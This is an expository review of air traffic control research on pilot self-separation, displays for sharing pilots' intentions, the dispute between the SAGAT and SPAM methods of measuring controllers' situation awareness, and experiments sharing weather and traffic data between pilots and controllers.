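The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, working with NASA, tested free flight from the pilots' side. In its design, every aircraft broadcasts its position and velocity. A computer in each cockpit projects the flight paths five minutes ahead and, if it finds a conflict, suggests one horizontal and one vertical maneuver, either of which would resolve it. Because of the geometry of the conflict, the maneuvers suggested to the two crews move their aircraft apart, so the crews don't need to negotiate. If one crew does nothing, the other's maneuver is still enough to resolve the conflict.

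Airline pilots flew simulated cruise flights in up to three times the average traffic of Western Europe, with conflicts nine times as frequent as in current traffic. Hoekstra reports that pilots' workload in normal traffic matched that of ordinary controlled flight, and that they rated safety about as high as under air traffic control. The project leader told the journalist Ian Sheppard that the team had expected a dramatic increase in workload. Hoekstra argues that the system can handle more traffic because each new aircraft brings a crew to look after it, whereas a controller has to look after every aircraft in the sector.

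In NLR's first trials, the computers did not exchange pilots' plans, and aircraft that turned or leveled off set off sudden alerts. Crews often used the radio to ask what the other aircraft meant to do. NLR then added a rule that no pilot may start a maneuver that would create a conflict within the next five minutes, and marked the forbidden headings, speeds and climb rates on the cockpit displays. With this rule, a pilot doesn't need to know whether another aircraft will turn, because it is not allowed to turn if that would cause a conflict. Hoekstra concludes that self-separation can work safely without aircraft sharing their plans, although sharing them might make flights more efficient.

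The evidence for safety is weaker than the evidence on workload. Rare failures cannot be detected from pilots' opinions of safety, and Hoekstra acknowledges that the actual level of safety is hard to determine. In *NASA Langley and NLR Research of Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management*, Ballin, Hoekstra and colleagues report that crews sometimes lost separation when they had to merge into dense traffic near an airport, and that practice did not help. In *Ecological Approach to Pilot Traffic Awareness*, Van Dam (2014) found only a few minor losses of separation in a later series of simulations. But displays that showed pilots exactly how close they could get to other aircraft sometimes led them to fly near the limit.

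In 2004, NASA ran a joint simulation with 22 airline pilots and five controllers. *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace* (Lee, Prevot and colleagues, 2005) describes four conditions. In one, controllers managed every aircraft. In the other three, they managed about 30 percent fewer, while a growing number of self-separating aircraft flew through the same sectors. Controllers' workload fell and stayed low, even when the peak in one sector rose from 26 aircraft to 44. Workload had risen in the 1997 experiment, but controllers there were still responsible for every aircraft, whereas in 2004 the self-separating pilots had to avoid all other traffic.

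The controllers still thought the mixed traffic was less safe. There were 3, 4, 5 and 7 losses of separation in the four conditions, but the amount of traffic also rose, and Lee and colleagues caution that each loss had its own circumstances. The controllers worried mainly about their role as a backup. To keep workload down, the designers had reduced the self-separating aircraft to small labels on the radar display, and the system warned controllers of conflicts involving these aircraft only three minutes ahead. Controllers felt this was too late to start making decisions about aircraft they had not been following. Showing them more would help them step in, but would also bring back the workload that self-separation was meant to remove. Many of the late warnings occurred because the simulated pilots were simplified, so a real system might produce fewer, but the controllers would still know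 little about the aircraft involved.

### What became of free flight

Self-separation remained a research concept. *iFly Publishable Final Activity Report* (Blom and Klompstra, 2012) summarizes a European project that ran from 2007 to 2011 and studied transferring responsibility for separation entirely to pilots. As of 2026, controllers still hold separation authority over aircraft flying under instrument flight rules in US en-route airspace. Pilots may not deviate from a clearance without getting it amended, except in an emergency or to follow an instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

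Current practice most resembles the direct-routes condition of the four tested in the 1997 experiment, though only partly. Airlines can plan direct routes in much of the high-altitude airspace, and controllers often approve shortcuts, but pilots still ask before going around a storm. Published routes also remain in use, especially where traffic is heavy. The move toward direct routes began before the experiment, and by 1998, according to the National Research Council, an FAA program already let airlines file direct or wind-favored routes at 29,000 ft and above. Controllers now have software that predicts conflicts well ahead. The Jacksonville controllers in the experiment did not, so the extra workload they reported on direct routes may not apply today.

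## Tests of sharing intentions and other information

In the 1997 experiment, controllers had to keep less predictable traffic apart with no new tools. In *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000) tested a display that showed controllers what altitude, heading or speed each pilot was aiming for, to restore some of the lost predictability. They thought this might work better than software that makes decisions for controllers, because such software can leave them out of the loop.

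### A window showing pilots' targets

Ten controllers from five en-route centers worked a fictional high-altitude sector at the FAA's technical center. Each completed three 45-minute runs with an ordinary radar display and paper strips, and three with an extra window on the radar screen. The window had a line for each aircraft that was changing altitude, heading or speed, up to the ten most recent. "AWE998 C A350", for example, meant that flight AWE998 was climbing to 35,000 ft. The line disappeared when the aircraft reached its target. The staff playing the pilots sent this information as they began each maneuver. In a real system, the aircraft's computer would send it by datalink, a digital radio connection.

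In the earlier example of two aircraft on crossing paths, the window would have shown the controller, as soon as aircraft B began to climb, that B was going to stop at 31,000 ft. The window gave no warning before a maneuver started.

Unlike the 1997 experiment, this one used self-separation throughout, and pilots could maneuver without telling the controller. Controllers had to assume that every cockpit had a traffic display and that pilots were working out conflicts on a radio frequency controllers could not hear. If two aircraft did not seem to be separating, the controller could warn both crews and then advise a maneuver, such as a descent. The pilots could ignore the advice. Most aircraft followed scripts that kept them safely apart, but each run included at least one pair that would lose separation unless the controller intervened. Controllers did not know which pairs these were.

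The controllers found the arrangement very frustrating. They would normally have separated two aircraft long before the planes came close, but here they had to watch them converge and wonder whether the pilots would take their advice. They found this more work than solving the problem themselves and moving on. They rated the realism of the simulation at 4.6 out of 10.

### What the window changed

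| Measure | Without window | With window | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew whether aircraft were following advice (SAGAT) | 6.1% | 18.8% | Yes |
| Flights completed per run | 22.37 | 23.37 | Yes |
| Observers' rating for correcting own errors, out of 8 | 6.10 | 6.42 | Yes |
| Mental workload (part of NASA-TLX) | 4.2 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Controllers' radio transmissions per run | 126.0 | 105.7 | No |
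| Heading changes per aircraft | 0.57 | 0.20 | No (p = .057) |

The number of conflicts did not differ significantly either. But each run had so few scripted failures that the experiment was unlikely to detect a change in safety.

Endsley and colleagues emphasize the threefold rise in controllers' knowledge of whether aircraft were following advice. But even with the window, controllers were wrong more than four times out of five. This was also the only one of 19 SAGAT questions on which the two displays differed significantly overall, and chance would produce about one such difference in 19. The improvement may still be real, since the window showed directly whether an aircraft was moving toward the altitude or heading that the controller had advised. But the window also showed which aircraft were climbing, descending or turning, and controllers did not answer questions about these movements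 significantly better. They also did not get better at naming the pairs of aircraft that would lose separation, and predicting such losses is the main reason a controller needs to know pilots' intentions.

The published tables compare the two displays on 77 measures of performance, workload and SA. Four of the differences were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The strongest was an increase in mental workload with the window (F(1, 9) = 23.10, p < .001), although overall workload scores did not change. Endsley and colleagues attribute the increase to monitoring a second display. Controllers complained that the window was hard to place without covering radar data, and that they had to search for the aircraft each line referred to. Many would have preferred to see the information as part of the radar picture, which Endsley and colleagues recommend for future versions.

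Endsley and colleagues suggest that controllers stopped repeating their advice once they could see a pilot maneuvering correctly, which would explain the drop in radio calls. The extra completed flight is harder to interpret, because controllers handled the same number of flights with either display and aircraft spent about the same time in the sector.

Neither condition used ordinary control, so the experiment cannot show how much SA or safety the controllers lost under self-separation, or how much of that loss the window recovered. Endsley and colleagues write in the executive summary that the study demonstrated that controllers could work with simulated free flight, but they acknowledge in the discussion that it was not a real assessment of whether self-separation is feasible or desirable.

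### The dispute over SAGAT

The finding about advice depends on SAGAT, and researchers disagree about how well SAGAT measures SA. The main alternative is to time answers to live questions, as Willems and Truitt did. In the version used by the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), all the displays stay visible while the controller answers. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, argue that good SA sometimes means knowing where to find a fact rather than remembering it. A controller doesn't need to memorize a call sign that is on the screen. If this is right, some of the low SAGAT scores in the replay study may only show that controllers rely on the display for such details.

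Endsley objects that a question asked during the work gives the controller an extra task and draws attention to its subject, which may change the SA being measured. A slow answer may also just mean that the controller is busy. SPAM partly addresses this problem by having the controller pick up a telephone line before hearing the question. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer.

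That experiment, first published in a journal in 1998, compared SAGAT and SPAM. Twelve instructors worked one 30-minute scenario with each method. Each scenario had three questions about the present and three about the future, such as whether two named aircraft would come into conflict. One measure of performance was the number of control actions remaining at the end, where fewer meant more efficient work.

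SAGAT predicted the number of actions controllers had left much better than SPAM did. Correct SAGAT answers, together with the controllers' ratings of their own effort, accounted for 74 percent of the variation. The time taken to answer SPAM questions about the future accounted for 13 percent. Controllers who knew more about the future had fewer actions left, but those who knew more about the present had more. The four who did well only on the present had an average of 24 actions left, against 8 for the two who did well only on the future. Durso and colleagues conclude that controllers may attend to the present at the expense of the future. If so, averaging all of a controller's SAGAT answers could hide the difference between knowing the present and knowing the future.

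The 74 percent is probably too high, because the study had only 12 participants and the analysis admitted predictors with p values as high as .15. SPAM also did better than SAGAT at predicting an expert's evaluation of each controller. SPAM answers and a workload rating accounted for 53 percent of the variation in these evaluations, compared with 14 percent for SAGAT. Here the useful SPAM predictor was the number of correct answers about the present, not the speed of the answers.

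Endsley and colleagues used both kinds of question in the 2000 study. An experimenter posing as the controller of a neighboring sector asked eight questions in each run, without the separate telephone step. Controllers answered 95 percent correctly, so any difference had to come from the speed of their answers. Slower answers to questions about comprehension and projection were associated with fewer conflicts, the opposite of what the method assumes and of what Durso and colleagues had found. Endsley and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that controllers who were having problems may have felt rushed and answered faster. Answer times were also unrelated to SAGAT accuracy on the same topics.

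SAGAT did not do much better. Combined SAGAT scores predicted none of the five performance measures. Endsley and colleagues argue that combining the answers is inappropriate because a controller may know one thing and not another, so they tested the questions individually. Five questions together accounted for 28.7 percent of the variation in the number of conflicts. But they used stepwise regression, in which a program selects whichever predictors fit the data best. With about 20 questions and 13 measures, some good fits would occur by chance. As in some of the 1997 tests, the analysis also treated about 60 runs from ten controllers as independent. Endsley and colleagues do not report whether better answers went with fewer conflicts or with more, so these regressions provide little support for SAGAT.

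Observers' ratings of situation awareness accounted for 73 percent of the variation in their overall ratings of performance but only about 9 percent of the variation in conflicts, so the observers may have been judging much the same thing in both ratings. When controllers answered more SAGAT questions about comprehension and projection correctly, they tended to rate their own understanding lower (r = −.33).

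SAGAT also has a practical drawback. Each run stopped four times for about five minutes, and controllers rated the interference at 5.2 out of 10. They found the live questions much less disruptive and said that other controllers often ask them similar questions.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well. She found SAGAT more sensitive. It detected a difference in SA that researchers expected in 94 percent of the studies that used it as intended and 85.5 percent of all SAGAT studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM.

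Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley calculated these results. She scored a study as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations between SA and performance was significant, however many were not. She also left nonsignificant correlations out of the averages. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average for SAGAT, SPAM and similar measures fell from .46 to .29. They add that she scored sensitivity by the same rule. Under that rule, the 2000 display study would count as a success for SAGAT because of one question out of 19.

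In a larger analysis, Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of .26, which means SA accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range of −.15 to .60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on 14 earlier reviews, still recommends SAGAT as best practice, although the evidence for its validity comes mainly from Endsley's reviews of other people's studies. SAGAT is therefore a reasonable way to find out what controllers know, but a higher score is only weak evidence that they will control traffic more safely.

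### Sharing weather and traffic data

The window sent information only from pilots to controllers. In a project funded partly by NASA, Endsley worked with John Hansman and Todd Farley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on sharing it in both directions. They first compared the 1994 analysis of controllers with a similar analysis of airline pilots. In *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System*, Endsley, Hansman and Farley (1998) report that the two groups have much the same main goals, such as avoiding conflicts and dealing with bad weather, but pursue them differently.

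Pilots seem to make a single judgment about separation rather than apply the fixed vertical and horizontal minimums that controllers use. When resolving a conflict, controllers consider the rest of the traffic and how many further changes will be needed to get the aircraft back on its route, while pilots concentrate on the immediate problem. Each side also lacks information that the other could supply. Pilots need to know how long they have to comply with a clearance, but controllers rarely tell them. Controllers often know little about the winds or what a particular aircraft can do.

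Endsley, Hansman and Farley argue that such differences matter most when pilots and controllers share control. If controllers decide and pilots comply, the pilots have less need to see the same picture. The researchers give the example of TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system. After it was introduced, controllers had to deal with pilots maneuvering unexpectedly in response to its alerts.

Sharing information could also make it less clear who decides. Farley (1999), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller Re-Route*, points out that controllers usually defer to pilots about storms because pilots have better weather data, while pilots defer to controllers about traffic because controllers have better traffic data. If both have the same data, neither has this reason to defer, and authority may be "up for grabs". Midkiff and Hansman had earlier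 found that pilots were more willing to question controllers when they knew their own information was at least as good.

Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Shared Information on Pilot-Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, tested whether sharing information would lead pilots and controllers to cooperate or compete. Six pairs, each made up of a pilot and an en-route controller, worked three ten-minute scenarios twice, for 36 runs in total. The simulated sector had storms and 12 to 18 aircraft. In half the runs, only the pilot could see the weather and only the controller could see the traffic. In the other half, both participants could see the weather and the traffic. The scenarios included hazards that required a response, so the researchers could judge from participants' actions whether they had noticed them.

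Controllers showed awareness of 50 percent of the weather hazards without shared data and 94 percent with it. Pilots showed awareness of none of the traffic hazards without shared data and 56 percent with it, although controllers sometimes resolved a conflict before the pilot had a chance to react. All five losses of separation occurred without shared data. If sharing made no difference and the losses were independent, all five would occur in the same condition about 6 percent of the time.

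The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because controllers in the runs without sharing had no weather display, whereas real controllers had a limited one. They were also working an unfamiliar sector, without a conflict alert or a data controller. Farley and colleagues think the weather picture was especially important. Without it, controllers could not foresee where pilots would need to go, so they mostly granted whatever route a pilot asked for and then had to deal with the effects on other traffic. The experiment cannot separate the effect of showing weather to controllers from the effect of showing traffic to pilots, because both kinds of data were always shared together.

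Sharing information led to more discussion, most of it apparently cooperative. Pilots and controllers volunteered more suggestions for specific routes, though the difference was not quite significant (p < .09). Controllers also gave pilots more weather advice (p < .01), and workload did not change consistently for either group. Farley and colleagues interpret this as collaboration and do not describe any contest over who should decide. However, they report only how many suggestions and advisories were made, without saying how often one side refused what the other wanted. The pairs also worked under ordinary procedures, so the controller's authority over separation was not in dispute.

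All six controllers rated the weather data "very valuable", but they disagreed about showing traffic to pilots. Some thought it could help when lining up arrivals near an airport. Others worried that it would make pilots "less complacent" about following clearances. In the 2000 display study, pilots were free to refuse controllers' advice, and controllers could not tell from the window whether a pilot would take it until the maneuver had begun.
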